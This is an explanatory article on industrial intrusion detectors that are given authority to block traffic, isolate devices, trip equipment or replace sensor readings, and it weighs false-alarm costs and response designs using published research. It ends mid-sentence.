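# Learned detectors with authority to isolate, trip or reconfigure industrial processes

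## How a detector becomes a controller

Waterworks, refineries, power stations and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical processes. Attackers have used these systems to damage equipment and cut off electricity, and in response researchers have developed detectors meant to notice an attack while it is under way. Many of these are learned detectors, which use a decision rule derived from data by machine learning, whereas older designs use a rule written by an engineer. Most detectors, learned or not, raise an alarm when something looks wrong, and a person decides how to respond.

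In some designs, the detector's output itself blocks a message, disconnects a device, stops a machine or replaces a sensor reading. Such a detector has authority, meaning permission to change the process or its network without a person's approval. *Awareness and Reaction Strategies for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Cazorla, Alcaraz and Lopez, 2015) states that an immediate automatic reaction can stop a failure from spreading through connected infrastructure, but that an incorrect one can be catastrophic.

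### The control loop and what a detector reads

NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, a breaker or a motor. The loop repeats, with a cycle time ranging from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that does this one job in a fixed cycle. Operators watch the process on a screen and change set points.

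Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and actuators, often fully separate from the ordinary controls. It brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold, so plants have long let machines stop equipment without human approval. A learned detector with this kind of authority changes the rule that triggers the action. An engineer chose the safety system's threshold for a stated reason and can test it by pushing one measurement past it, whereas a learned rule may depend on dozens of quantities at once, and nobody wrote down why its boundary lies where it does.

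Detectors draw on two main sources of data, network traffic and process values. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) reviews 609 papers on industrial intrusion detection and gives a simple example of each. The traffic example uses Modbus, an industrial protocol that by default cannot check who sent a command. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, labels each packet benign or malicious based on a few features (source, destination, length and the commanded set point). Training it requires examples of both, and recordings of real attacks on safety-critical plants are hard to obtain.

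In the process-value example, a water tank with an inlet valve, an algorithm searches records of normal operation for relations that always hold, such as the level being below the maximum whenever the valve is open. Any violation raises an alarm. This method needs no attack data. Because it checks only whether the relations hold, it catches the physical consequences of an attack however the attacker got in, but it also flags harmless states that were missing from the training records.

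A more common design predicts the next measurement and looks at the error. In 2016 Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, sorted such detectors by what they do with that error, the residual $r_k = |y_k - \hat{y}_k|$ between the observed value and the predicted one at time $k$. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever $r_k$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. A stateful test adds up small errors over time, for example with the statistic

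$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + r_k - \delta),$$

where the constant $\delta$ keeps the sum near zero in normal operation. The alarm comes when $S$ passes its threshold, and the sum then restarts from zero. The difference showed in a room-sized water treatment testbed. The researchers made an acid pump ignore its "off" commands while it reported that it was off, and only the stateful test caught it.

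The prediction can come from physics or from data. For the testbed's water tank, Urbina and colleagues used a mass balance (the change in level is inflow minus outflow, divided by the area of the tank), so that detector is model-based rather than learned. Acidity behaves less simply, so they fitted models to recorded behaviour. A learned predictor for the tank would need no equations, but it would be accurate only under conditions like those in its training records, a limitation that matters little if the detector only displays a message on a screen.

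### From alarm to action

An intrusion detection system only raises an alarm. An intrusion prevention system puts the detector in the path of the traffic, so it can block a suspect command before it arrives. Automatic response is the broader term for any protective action that an alarm starts without waiting for a person. A detector in the path can stop the first malicious command, but every legitimate command also passes through it, and if it slows down or crashes, so does the control loop behind it. A detector outside the path adds no delay, but by the time it responds, the first malicious command has already reached the equipment. Lamberts and colleagues warn that in an industrial setting, simply blocking suspicious traffic may do more harm than the suspected attack.

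A detector can isolate, trip or reconfigure parts of a process. Isolating cuts a device or network segment off from the rest of the network. At the water tank, for example, a network switch could close the port of a laptop that has begun sending odd set points to the PLC. Tripping stops equipment or disconnects it for protection, as when the inlet pump shuts down because the level and flow readings no longer match. Reconfiguring keeps the process running with changed inputs, control logic or network paths, as when the PLC replaces the level sensor's reading with a level calculated from the flows.

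A false alarm makes each of these actions harmful. If the laptop belonged to an engineer who was correcting a real fault, isolating it blocks the correction. If the pump was fine, tripping it lets the tank run dry. If the sensor was right, the PLC is now controlling the process from an estimate that becomes less accurate each minute. The third error is perhaps the worst, because the plant keeps running and the screen may show nothing unusual.

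How much harm a false alarm does also depends on how much the design lets a person intervene. Cazorla and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response. In notification, the operator gets an alarm and works out a response. In manual response, the operator launches an action that engineers configured beforehand. Automatic response involves no human step. Splitting automatic response in two gives a useful scale of four levels.

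| Level | After an alarm | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The operator gets a message and works out what to do | The operator loses time |
| Act after approval | The system proposes an action and waits | The operator loses time, or approves a wrong action |
| Act unless vetoed | A countdown starts, and the action follows unless the operator stops it | A wrong action follows if nobody objects in time |
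| Act and report | The action follows at once, and the operator learns of it afterwards | A wrong action follows |

Only the lower two rows of the table, "act unless vetoed" and "act and report", involve authority in the sense used here. "Act unless vetoed" counts because silence during a countdown isn't approval. If the countdown lasts ten seconds and the operator needs two minutes to find out what is going on, it is in practice the same as "act and report". A single detector can also have different levels of authority for different actions. For example, it may be allowed to disconnect a visitor's laptop but not to stop a compressor.

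The reason to move down the table is to respond faster. The time to the unsafe state, which runs from the start of an attack or fault until the process leaves its safe limits, can be short. In the testbed of Urbina and colleagues, an attacker who falsified the acidity reading could bring the water below pH 5, acidic enough to damage membranes and pipes, in under three minutes against two of the three fitted models and in a little over five against the best one. These times indicate how quickly the process can change, although a faster response would not have helped in those runs because the attacker stayed below the alarm threshold throughout. NIST's guide calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations but grants that people may be unable to meet some timing requirements reliably.

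### STPA-Sec and the four types of unsafe control action

Once a detector can act, its classification accuracy is no longer enough to show that it is safe. An engineer also has to know how each action affects the plant, given the plant's state and the timing of the action. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working this out, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is its standard practical guide. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, whereas older methods look for a chain of broken parts. This suits detectors because they can trip a healthy plant even when every component works as designed. STPA-Sec extends the method to deliberate attacks.

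Khan (2019), in *Identification and Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities in Industrial Control Systems*, walks through the four steps with a fire sprinkler.

1. The analyst defines the losses and the hazards. A loss is an outcome that the owner can't accept, here a building on fire. A hazard, in the wording of VTT, the Finnish research centre, is a precursor state that designers can eliminate or control. Here it is a fire that the system does not suppress in time.
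2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. A controller detects smoke and starts the sprinkler.
3. The analyst goes through every control action and looks for ways in which it could lead to the hazard. The command to start the sprinkler might come too long after the smoke.
4. The analyst works backwards to causes. An attacker might have injected false readings, so that the controller's picture of the building is wrong.

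The result is a list of new requirements. For the sprinkler, Khan lists a fire extinguisher, which works outside the compromised loop, and management rules that keep the extinguisher in working order. Khan assumes the attacker is already inside the system, so relying on the firewall to stop the attack is not an acceptable answer.

Step three rests on a fixed list of four types. In the version of Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a control action is unsafe if

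- its absence leads to a hazard;
- its presence leads to a hazard;
- it would be safe in itself but comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

Whether an action belongs on the list depends on the state of the plant. Opening a turbine's gas valve is routine. But if the turbine has just lost its electrical load, the same command drives it to overspeed, and in Khan's scenario the shaft breaks apart. Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, handle this by listing the variables that a controller's choice depends on and working through their combinations. For one industrial chiller they list eight variables, one with three possible values and seven with two, which makes 384 combinations for a single controller. They get their first safety constraints by inverting the hazards, so "the chiller operates beyond its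 limits" becomes "the chiller must not operate beyond its limits". They refine these constraints in later steps.

### Two places in the diagram

In an STPA diagram, commands run down from components with more authority to those with less, and feedback runs back up. A passive monitor belongs on the feedback side. NIST notes that a typical monitoring system has no direct connection between sensors and actuators, and that sensor values go to a station where a person analyses them. The monitor may mislead that person, which an analyst using STPA would record as inadequate feedback, but any action on the plant that follows is taken by the person, the PLC or the safety system.

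Connecting the same output to a network switch or a pump adds a downward arrow to the diagram. The detector is then a controller, alongside the PLC, the operator and the safety system, even if its software has not changed. An analyst has to check each of its commands against the four types of unsafe control action. The detector also needs its own feedback, because if it orders a valve shut and receives no signal showing whether the valve closed, it cannot determine when to stop.

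The detector also needs constraints, and these can be awkward to meet. In the tank example, the tank may overflow if the PLC loses its level signal while the inlet valve is open. Inverting that hazard gives the constraint that the detector must not isolate the level sensor while the inlet valve is open, unless the PLC has a second source for the level. But a random forest that reads packet lengths and addresses has no input for the valve's position, so it could classify every packet correctly and still break the constraint. Somebody has to add inputs that show whether isolation is safe, or put a fixed interlock between the detector and the switch.

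Every controller in STPA has a process model, an internal representation of the plant's state. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, observes that accidents often occur when that model is wrong. In an ordinary PLC, an engineer can read the process model from the program. In a learned detector, the fitted rule takes its place, and the causes of an error may date from long before the detector was deployed. Qi and colleagues surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with machine learning, most of them about vehicles, ships and robots, and found that the majority analysed only operation after deployment. They argue that this misses causes in data collection, training and the structure of the model. For example, a detector trained on one summer's records might disconnect a pump in the first frost, and inspecting the pump would not reveal why.

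Attackers can also exploit the detector's authority over the process. Khan lists the malicious causes to consider in step four: false commands, false feedback, components knocked out of service, and messages delayed or dropped. If the detector only monitors, false feedback either hides an attack or wastes the operator's time. If it can also trip equipment, an intruder who cannot reach a pump can make the detector stop it by sending traffic that resembles an attack on the pump. Attackers have targeted components with the power to stop a plant before. The Triton malware, which became public in December 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi industrial facility, but the attempt failed.

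### False alarms per year

Suppose a detector gives one verdict a second, and that on a healthy plant each verdict is wrong with probability one in a million. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms is

$$31{,}536{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \approx 31.5 \text{ a year},$$

or one every eleven or twelve days. For the operator of a monitor that is a nuisance, and a fairly mild one. For a detector that acts and reports, it is 31.5 actions a year that the plant did not need. If the action is to trip, each one is an unplanned stop, in an industry where, as NIST points out, operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead.

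A false-alarm probability of one in a million is also optimistic. Urbina and colleagues set the thresholds in their acid-pump demonstration for a probability of 0.01, which would mean 864 false alarms a day at one verdict a second. They argue against quoting such rates and prefer the expected time between false alarms. Even a rate of 0.1% can produce many false alarms if the detector gives verdicts often, and most of its alarms can be false if attacks are rare.

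The biggest problem is that attacks are rare. Suppose a plant suffers one real attack in ten years and the detector never misses. At 31.5 false alarms a year, it acts wrongly about 315 times for each correct action, so any given alarm has roughly a 0.3% chance of being real. This is the base-rate fallacy: a test that is almost never wrong about a healthy plant can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Cazorla and colleagues require a response to do less harm than the attack it answers. That requirement is far too weak here, because the harm averted in the one real case would have to exceed 315 times the harm of a wrong action before the detector did any net good.

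Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker who knows the threshold push the process further without setting off the alarm. Urbina and colleagues measured this trade-off on their water tank. With the stateful test, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes was strict enough to keep hidden attacks from spilling water, and they judged that rate tolerable. It may well be tolerable for a monitor, but a detector that closes the inlet valve on each alarm would close it more than eight times a day, even with a first-principles model of a process about as simple as any in industry. They estimated the rate from an eight-hour run without attacks, which is long enough for about three such alarms.

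Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million consecutive verdicts without a false alarm. At one verdict a second, that takes 35 days of normal operation, assuming that the verdicts are independent and the season doesn't affect the rate. Published evaluations are rarely so thorough. The papers that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed used 1.3 datasets on average. False alarms also increase with the number of detectors. Urbina and colleagues recorded traffic at a large American water facility with 106 PLCs under one master station. If each PLC had a detector with a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate and one verdict a second, the site could expect about 3,300 false alarms a year, or nine a day.

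The detector's verdicts are not independent, because whatever causes a false one, such as a sticking valve or an unfamiliar grade of raw material, is generally still present a second later. The average is still 31.5 false verdicts a year, but they come in bursts, separated by long quiet periods in which operators learn to trust the detector. During a burst, the detector can trip a pump again as soon as someone restarts it, or isolate several devices one after another for the same mistaken reason.

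Clustering also weakens the simplest safeguard, which is to act only on two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, the probability of two consecutive false verdicts would be one in a trillion, and the rule would allow a wrong action about once in 30,000 years. But if each false verdict has an even chance of being followed by another, the rule allows about eight wrong actions a year.

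## Replacing a suspect sensor reading in a simulated chemical reactor

Replacing a sensor reading seems to be the mildest action a detector can take in a plant, because no machine stops. In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues tested this on a simulated chemical reactor, both with and without attacks. Their detector compares each reading with the prediction of a linear model, which is derived from the reactor's equations rather than learned. The researchers set the detector's thresholds by running simulations.

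### The reactor and its weak point

The reactor is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in control engineering. Two gases, A and C, react in a vessel of 122 cubic metres to form a liquid product. A purge valve lets gas out to hold the pressure down. In steady operation the plant makes 100 kilomoles of product an hour at 2700 kPa. The shutdown limit is 3000 kPa, because a higher pressure could damage the equipment or cause an explosion. Purging wastes A and C, so the plant is cheapest to run close to that limit.

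Before building the detector, Cárdenas and colleagues looked for the sensor most worth protecting. They falsified the readings for the production rate, the pressure, and the share of A in the purged gas, one at a time. Only a false pressure reading could make the reactor unsafe. When they set that reading to its minimum at hour 10, the controller turned down the purge valve to raise the pressure, which was actually normal, and the real pressure passed 3000 kPa almost 19 hours later. Cutting off a signal had much less effect. In 20 runs where the controller had to work for 20 hours from the last value received, the pressure never exceeded 2900 kPa.

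### Adding up small errors

The detector's model has the form

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k), \qquad \hat{y}(k) = C\,x(k),$$

where $x$ is the state of the plant, $u$ the commands from the controller and $\hat{y}$ the predicted readings. Cárdenas and colleagues obtained the matrices by linearising a detailed simulation around its steady state. The commands are the model's only input, so a false sensor reading cannot corrupt the prediction directly.

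For each sensor, the detector then compares the received reading $\tilde{y}$ with the prediction, using the stateful test that Urbina and colleagues later applied to water treatment, known as a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

$$S(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(k-1) + |\tilde{y}(k) - \hat{y}(k)| - b\bigr).$$

For the pressure sensor, the researchers set $b$ to 4.1 kPa, slightly more than the average gap in 10,000 attack-free simulations of 40 hours each.

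Raising the alarm threshold $\tau$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. The tradeoff was favorable on this reactor because the number of false alarms fell exponentially as the threshold rose, while the detection time grew only linearly. For the pressure sensor, a threshold of 4,900 still produced one false alarm in 20 runs, so Cárdenas and colleagues chose 10,000.

If an attacker reported half the true pressure, the reading would be about 1,350 kPa below the prediction. Each sample would then add about 1,346 to the running total, which would pass 10,000 on the eighth sample. A reading only 10% too low would add about 266 per sample and take 38 samples to pass 10,000. The researchers accepted delays of up to a couple of hours because, by their estimate, the reactor takes at least ten hours to become unsafe.

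### The replacement, with and without an attack

The response itself is one line of logic. If $S$ is above $\tau$, the controller receives $\hat{y}$, and otherwise it receives $\tilde{y}$.

Replacing the suspect reading works well against the attack that halves the reported pressure. Without a response, the real pressure reached 3000 kPa at hour 23.2. With the response, the detector caught the attack at hour 10.7 and the plant stayed safe. Cárdenas and colleagues report similar results for every attack their detector caught.

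An attacker who knows the model and the thresholds can avoid detection, so the replacement never starts. A constant falsification stays hidden for $n$ samples only if it is no larger than $\tau/n + b$. For 200 samples this bound is about 54 kPa, which is small compared with the 300 kPa between normal pressure and the limit. The most effective hidden attack began with tiny falsifications and made large ones only at the end, but at the chosen thresholds it did not push the reactor past 3000 kPa. The threshold kept the earlier falsifications small, and the reactor responded too slowly for a large one at the end to have much effect. The automatic response did not contribute, because it never switched on.

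The false-alarm test is the more interesting one for a detector with authority. Cárdenas and colleagues simulated 40 hours of plant operation 1,000 times without an attack, and the detector never raised an alarm. To see the effect of false alarms, they cut all three thresholds to a tenth and ran the simulations again. This time the detector regularly replaced good readings with predictions.

| Sensor with the false alarm | False alarms | Average pressure (kPa) | Highest pressure (kPa) |
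|---|---|---|---|
| None (original thresholds) | 0 | 2700.4 | 2757 |
| Production rate | 61 | 2710 | 2779 |
| Pressure | 106 | 2705 | 2794 |
| Share of A in the purge | 53 | 2706 | 2776 |

The paper's text gives the maximum pressure as 2779 kPa, but its table gives 2794 kPa. Both are more than 200 kPa below the limit, so a wrong replacement is close to harmless on this plant.

The 1,000 clean runs add up to 40,000 hours. There were no alarms in that time, so if a real plant behaves like the simulated one, we can be 95% confident that it would have less than one false alarm in about 18 months. With the lower thresholds there were 220 alarms in the same number of hours, or one every seven or eight days. Deliberately making a detector worse to study its mistakes is a good idea, and would work just as well for a learned detector. But the test has limits. Every run ended at hour 40, so no false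 alarm could keep the controller on the model for longer than that, and Cárdenas and colleagues report no run in which equipment failed during a false alarm.

### Why this plant is forgiving

The reactor is slow and behaves almost linearly near steady state. Because the pressure takes hours to move, the detector catches a large falsification while the plant is still near 2700 kPa, where the linear model is accurate. The model then keeps the plant there. If the detector caught the attack late, the model would take over at an unusual pressure, and its predictions would be least accurate when the controller depended on them. Some processes don't allow early detection. In *RISK* (2026), an attacker uses up the safety margin between two factory robots before being detected, and the robots collide even though the recovery procedure starts as designed.

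Cárdenas and colleagues call their response a temporary solution until a person investigates the alarm, and they think a couple of hours is an acceptable wait on this reactor. One reason for a time limit is that the model uses only the commands, so the pressure loop has no measurement while the replacement lasts. If the purge valve became partly blocked during that time, the real pressure would climb while the calculated pressure stayed near 2700 kPa.

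Returning to the real sensor is also slow. The total $S$ can fall by at most 4.1 per sample, but a halved reading adds about 1,346, so each hour that such an attack continues after the alarm takes at least 328 hours (nearly two weeks) of perfect agreement to undo. The published rule has no separate condition for returning to the sensor, so in practice somebody would have to reset it by hand.

The researchers also had a good model from the start. They point out that the Tennessee Eastman process is one of the few industrial control problems with a detailed public model. For most plants, building one from physics is difficult or too expensive. A learned predictor avoids that work, and its training data can include start-ups and changes of product, where a model linearised around one steady state does badly. But an engineer knows roughly where a linearised model stops being valid, and has no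 similar way to tell with a learned one.

Attacks can also stay hidden from detectors that use a learned predictor. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) tested learned detectors on a fuller version of the same process, with 41 measurements. An attacker who could see all the measurements and commands was able to calculate falsifications that the detectors missed but that could still drive the reactor pressure to an unsafe level. The paper proposed choosing new alarm thresholds that account for such an attacker.

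### Correcting a reading or using another sensor

Discarding a suspect reading also discards any accurate information left in it. *Mitigating Sensor Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems* (Cómbita, Cárdenas and Quijano, 2019) instead estimates how much the attacker has added to the reading and subtracts it. The paper tests this on a simulation of three connected water tanks, two of which have level sensors. It derives its linear model from data using a conventional identification method from control engineering, not machine learning.

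The method gives each sensor an observer, an algorithm that estimates all the levels while ignoring that sensor. If the sensor on tank 1 gives a false reading, its own observer is unaffected, but the observer for tank 2 uses that reading, so its estimates are wrong. The difference between the two observers' estimates of the level in tank 1 shows how large the falsification is.

It is hard to tell which sensor to correct, because water flows between the tanks and a false reading on one often sets off the alarm for the other. Cómbita and colleagues assume that an attacker falsifies only one sensor at a time. Their logic corrects the first sensor whose alarm goes off alone and ignores the other alarm until the first one clears. A separate check, using a filter already in the controller, confirms that an attack is still going on.

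One of the eight attacks shows why the extra logic matters. The performance measure is the accumulated error between each level and its set point, so lower values are better.

| Situation | Error, tank 1 | Error, tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.69 | 2.79 |
| Attack on sensor 1, no response | 6.79 | 2.85 |
| Conventional reconfiguration | 4.36 | 3.80 |
| Method of Cómbita and colleagues | 4.26 | 2.83 |

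The attack had barely affected tank 2. The conventional response improved tank 1 but raised the error in tank 2 by a third, because it also changed readings that were correct. The new method avoided this, but it depends heavily on the first alarm being right. If noise triggered the healthy sensor's alarm first, the method would change the wrong reading and leave the real attack uncorrected for as long as that alarm lasted.

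A neural network can do the estimating instead. In *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025), the network's output stays at zero until a detector detects an attack, then converges to the attack signal so that the controller can cancel it. This was again tested in simulation, on four tanks that an attacker tries to empty. The learned part of this design sets the size of the correction but not when it starts.

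Another option is to use a second real sensor. Robles-Durazno, Moradpoor and colleagues, in *PLC Memory Attack Detection and Response in a Clean Water Supply System*, built this into a working PLC at Edinburgh Napier University. In their physical testbed, a pump lifts water from a lower tank to a reservoir tank, and the PLC keeps the reservoir at a set level while demand varies. The attacker sends network packets that overwrite the PLC memory where sensor readings arrive. In one second, the attacker falsified about 670 of 1,000 readings.

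The detector is a rule written by engineers. It compares each reading with the one before, counts the jumps that are larger than the pump and the outflow could cause, and raises the alarm if there are too many. Humidity and turbulence in the water also made the readings jump, so the researchers loosened the thresholds.

After an alarm, the PLC changes its control strategy to suit the sensors that remain:

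1. It starts with cascade control, in which one loop based on the water level sets the target for a second loop based on the flow into the tank.
2. If the flow reading comes under attack, it switches to a single loop that uses the ultrasonic level sensor.
3. If the level reading comes under attack too, it uses a pressure sensor.
4. With no trustworthy sensor left, it runs the pump at a fixed speed.
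5. Finally, it stops the PLC's processor to prevent further damage.

This design has an advantage over the reactor design: for the first three steps, the controller still works from measurements, so a blocked pipe or a burst would show up in them. At a fixed pump speed the controller no longer uses measurements, and since demand varies, the tank will slowly fill or empty until somebody steps in.

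Robles-Durazno and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They read the sensor values directly from the analogue input channel, which the attacker cannot write to. In their test the attack then had no effect on the water level, though each control cycle was slightly delayed. Comparing the channel's value with the one in memory also helps to explain an alarm. If the values differ, somebody has overwritten the memory, and if they match but look strange, the sensor itself is probably faulty. Where such a channel exists, reading it seems a better first choice than any prediction, although it would not help if the attacker falsified the signal before it reached the PLC.

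The researchers leave machine learning to future work. A learned detector in the same position would need care, because while alarms persist the PLC can only move further down its list of strategies. The present rule checks each sensor separately, but a learned detector that checked them all together could mark several as false during an hour of unusual demand. The PLC would then run through its options and stop the process when nothing was wrong. Whether stopping is an acceptable last resort depends on the process. *CyFence* (2025) calls the choice of recovery "extremely context-dependent" and suggests switching to a second, simpler controller that attackers cannot reach, or shutting down where that is impractical.

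### When the predictor is learned

*Cyber-Resilient Digital Twins* (Homaei, Khazrak and colleagues, 2026) gives a learned detector roughly the authority that the linear model had in 2011. A digital twin is a model that runs alongside the plant. In this paper it is a neural network that predicts the next readings from the last ten, and its training penalizes predictions that break the conservation of water. A second network classifies the last 50 prediction errors as normal operation, an attack on one part of the plant or an attack on several. If its confidence in an attack exceeds 80%, the controller plans its commands from the predicted readings instead of the measured ones.

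The detection results come from recordings of two water testbeds. On the first, detecting an attack took 44 seconds on average and 127 at most. The false-alarm rate was 3.3%. At one decision a second, a healthy plant would run on predicted readings for about 48 minutes a day. Raising the confidence threshold to 90% lowers the rate to 1.1%, or about 16 minutes a day, and adds about 12 seconds to the detection time. The paper gives 9.5 minutes a day, which does not match its own 1.1% rate.

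That is far more than the reactor's zero alarms in 40,000 hours, though the comparison is loose because the reactor was a simulation. Much of the difference comes from the processes being protected. Homaei and colleagues defend against attacks on flows and pressures, which can run a pump dry or burst a pipe within a minute or so, and they exclude slower chemical attacks. A detector that must decide in under a minute can't wait for errors to accumulate the way the reactor's detector did.

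The false-alarm rate also varied by time of day, peaking at 8.7% between two and three in the afternoon, when operators changed set points at the end of a shift. The reactor method was limited to conditions near steady state, and this system is similarly limited to conditions like those in its training data. A false alarm during a set-point change is awkward because the controller would ignore the sensors while operators are deliberately changing the process. Homaei and colleagues suggest temporarily raising the confidence threshold during scheduled changes. When they moved the trained system to the second testbed without retraining, the false-alarm rate rose to 18.3%.

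Recordings can't react to new commands, so the researchers tested the control part on a separate physics-based simulation. Across 51 attacks, no reading went more than 10% past its limit, and on the first plant the disruption cost 56% less than an immediate shutdown. They calculate that the chance of such a violation could still be as high as 6.9%. Much of the success came from a safety margin that widens when the predictor is uncertain. Without it, the rate of safety violations on the first plant rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, even though detection was just as good. But the closed-loop results they report are for attacks. The test that Cárdenas and colleagues ran, with false alarms on a healthy plant, would better show whether this detector can safely have authority, given how often it would use that authority.

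The design improves on the older one in how it gives control back. It requires 60 normal verdicts in a row, then 30 seconds in which predictions and measurements differ by less than 5%. As a fallback, if the two differ by more than three times the expected error, the controller hands over to a fixed hardware failsafe, which may shut the plant down. But the formula for that difference, as written, uses the received readings, which the attacker may have falsified. A large enough falsification could trigger the shutdown that the design is meant to avoid.

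A gap between the predicted value and the sensor reading doesn't show which of the two is wrong. *BALLAST* (2026) adds a mass-balance check that does not depend on the learned predictor. If the prediction and the reading disagree but the water flows add up, the predictor is probably wrong. If they agree but the flows don't add up, somebody has probably manipulated the readings in a way that also misled the predictor. An attacker can defeat both rules by changing the readings and the command records together so that the flows still balance.

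*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) presents an algorithm that keeps a probability for each possible set of compromised sensors and disables only the suspect ones, rather than making an all-or-nothing switch. When it is unclear which sensors are compromised, the algorithm sends a small extra command, chosen so that the expected response differs from one possible set to another, and compares the results. This could resolve cases that passive monitoring leaves uncertain. But it also disturbs the process while some sensor readings may be false, which is risky in a reactor that runs as close as it can to its pressure limit.

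## Blocking traffic and isolating devices: prototypes, products and trials

Blocking traffic or isolating a device cuts off both the sensor readings and any commands sent over the same connection, whereas a detector that replaces a reading still gives the controller a value to use. Office security teams routinely isolate computers because losing a connection for an hour only inconveniences an employee. In a plant, the harm depends on what the equipment does when messages stop arriving.

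### What the controller experiences

A blocker's mildest action is to drop one packet. Modbus and many other industrial protocols can run over TCP, which resends a packet if no acknowledgement arrives, so one wrongly dropped packet causes a short delay. If the blocker also drops the retries, the sender eventually stops trying and reports a communication fault. Other control messages use UDP, which does not resend lost packets, so the receiver keeps using the old value until the next message arrives.

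A blocker can also end a session by sending both ends a message that the connection has closed. They detect this immediately and can reconnect unless the blocker also blocks the new connection.

Quarantine moves a device to a part of the network where it can't reach the systems it normally communicates with. *Towards Incident Response Orchestration and Automation for the Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2024) describes a prototype for smart electricity meters that creates a separate network segment, moves suspect systems into it and installs clean firmware or a patch there. An electricity meter can probably miss a few readings without much harm, but quarantining a PLC has the same effect on the rest of the plant as cutting its network cable.

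Rerouting sends the traffic along another path or to another device. The controller's traffic stops while the switches change over, and its messages may take longer to arrive afterwards.

During a gap in traffic, a PLC may hold the last value, move to a preset output or stop, depending on its programming. With the last value held, the pressure in the simulated reactor of Cárdenas and colleagues stayed within limits for 20 hours, but a water tank with an open inlet valve could overflow. If a blocker instead cuts off the operator's workstation, the PLC keeps controlling the process with its last set point, but the operator can no longer see or change the process from there.

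Many plants rely on a separate safety system to handle the consequences of such a gap. But Koelemij (2026) warns in *Incident response in process automation* that a cyber incident can affect the process, the operators' view of it and the safeguards at once. An isolation that is harmless during normal operation may therefore be dangerous during a real attack.

### Switching off the application or filtering its messages

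*Designing Actively Secure, Highly Available Industrial Automation Applications* (Tanveer, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) puts the blocker inside the PLC's software, using IEC 61499, a standard for building control programs out of reusable function blocks. Its example is a small lift with two cylinders, each controlled by its own PLC. One cylinder raises a box and the other pushes it off. The second PLC then sends a single true-or-false value to lower the lifting cylinder.

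The network cannot check who sent that value. When the researchers sent a forged packet, the lifting cylinder moved out of step with the other one, which could cause permanent damage in a real machine.

Their protective block sits between the network and the application logic. It runs Snort, a widely used program that compares traffic with written rules, so this detector is rule-based. An alarm can open a switch that cuts the application logic off from the network, which halts the lift until the attack ends. Alternatively, the block can discard the malicious packets while the application keeps running.

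| Situation | An alarm switches off the logic | The block filters traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The detector catches a forged message | The lift stops | The lift keeps running |
| False alarm on one genuine message | The lift stops until the alarm clears | The lift waits for the next message |
| The detector misses a forged message | The cylinder moves at the wrong time | The cylinder moves at the wrong time |

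Filtering is clearly better for availability. With the switch, an attacker can stop the lift by sending a few packets that match a Snort rule, and the lift stays stopped for as long as they keep coming. A false alarm also stops the lift. With the filter, a false alarm may have very little effect, because the PLC sends its data periodically and the next message can get through.

However, the filter works only if bad packets can be identified, while the switch requires only that an attack be detected. If the system detects a flood but can't separate forged values from genuine ones, stopping the lift may be safer, though stopping a cooling pump in the same situation would be the wrong choice.

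The researchers tested only part of the design. They ran Snort on an industrial PLC with a 600 MHz processor, but only in detection mode. The paper's abstract reports that the system prevented attacks, although the filtering arrangement had not been built. Snort missed more packets as traffic grew heavier, and the whole PLC froze when the attack tool sent a packet every microsecond. A filter on the same processor would face the same problem, because it would share computing power with the application it protects.

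Snort can't detect an attack that none of its rules describe. Tanveer and colleagues therefore propose machine learning as an option, using a lightweight algorithm because PLCs have little spare computing power. They also suggest turning newly detected attacks into Snort rules. An engineer could read such a rule before it took effect, which is an advantage over a learned model that blocks traffic directly. But if the rules took effect automatically, one false alarm could permanently block a legitimate message.

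### A learned filter inside the PLC

Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*, built a learned version of this idea. A relay program takes over the network port the PLC normally listens on. Every message from an operator's workstation goes to the relay first, and the relay passes approved traffic to the PLC over an internal connection.

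The detector works in three steps:

1. It calculates 14 features from packet headers and arrival times, such as packet size, the interval between packets and the number of ports that a sender uses.
2. An algorithm trained only on normal traffic, the Local Outlier Factor, compares how crowded the region around a new packet is with how crowded the regions around its nearest neighbours are. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means that the packet is unusual.
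3. A random forest assigns each unusual packet to one of six types of attack, and the type determines the response.

The system adds a firewall rule that drops all traffic from the sender's address when it detects a flood of traffic or repeated false commands. If it detects an attacker intercepting messages between two devices, it only logs the suspected address. Site operators can add their own responses.

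Das and colleagues tested this on a scale model of an oil terminal with twelve PLCs while it simulated the loading of tanker trucks. The filter added a median delay of 2.031 milliseconds and did not lengthen the PLC's control cycle. That delay is negligible for a water tank, but for a control loop with a strict deadline, the longest delays matter more than the median.

The anomaly detector missed no attacks and had a Matthews correlation of 0.998, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With no missed attacks, that score reduces to

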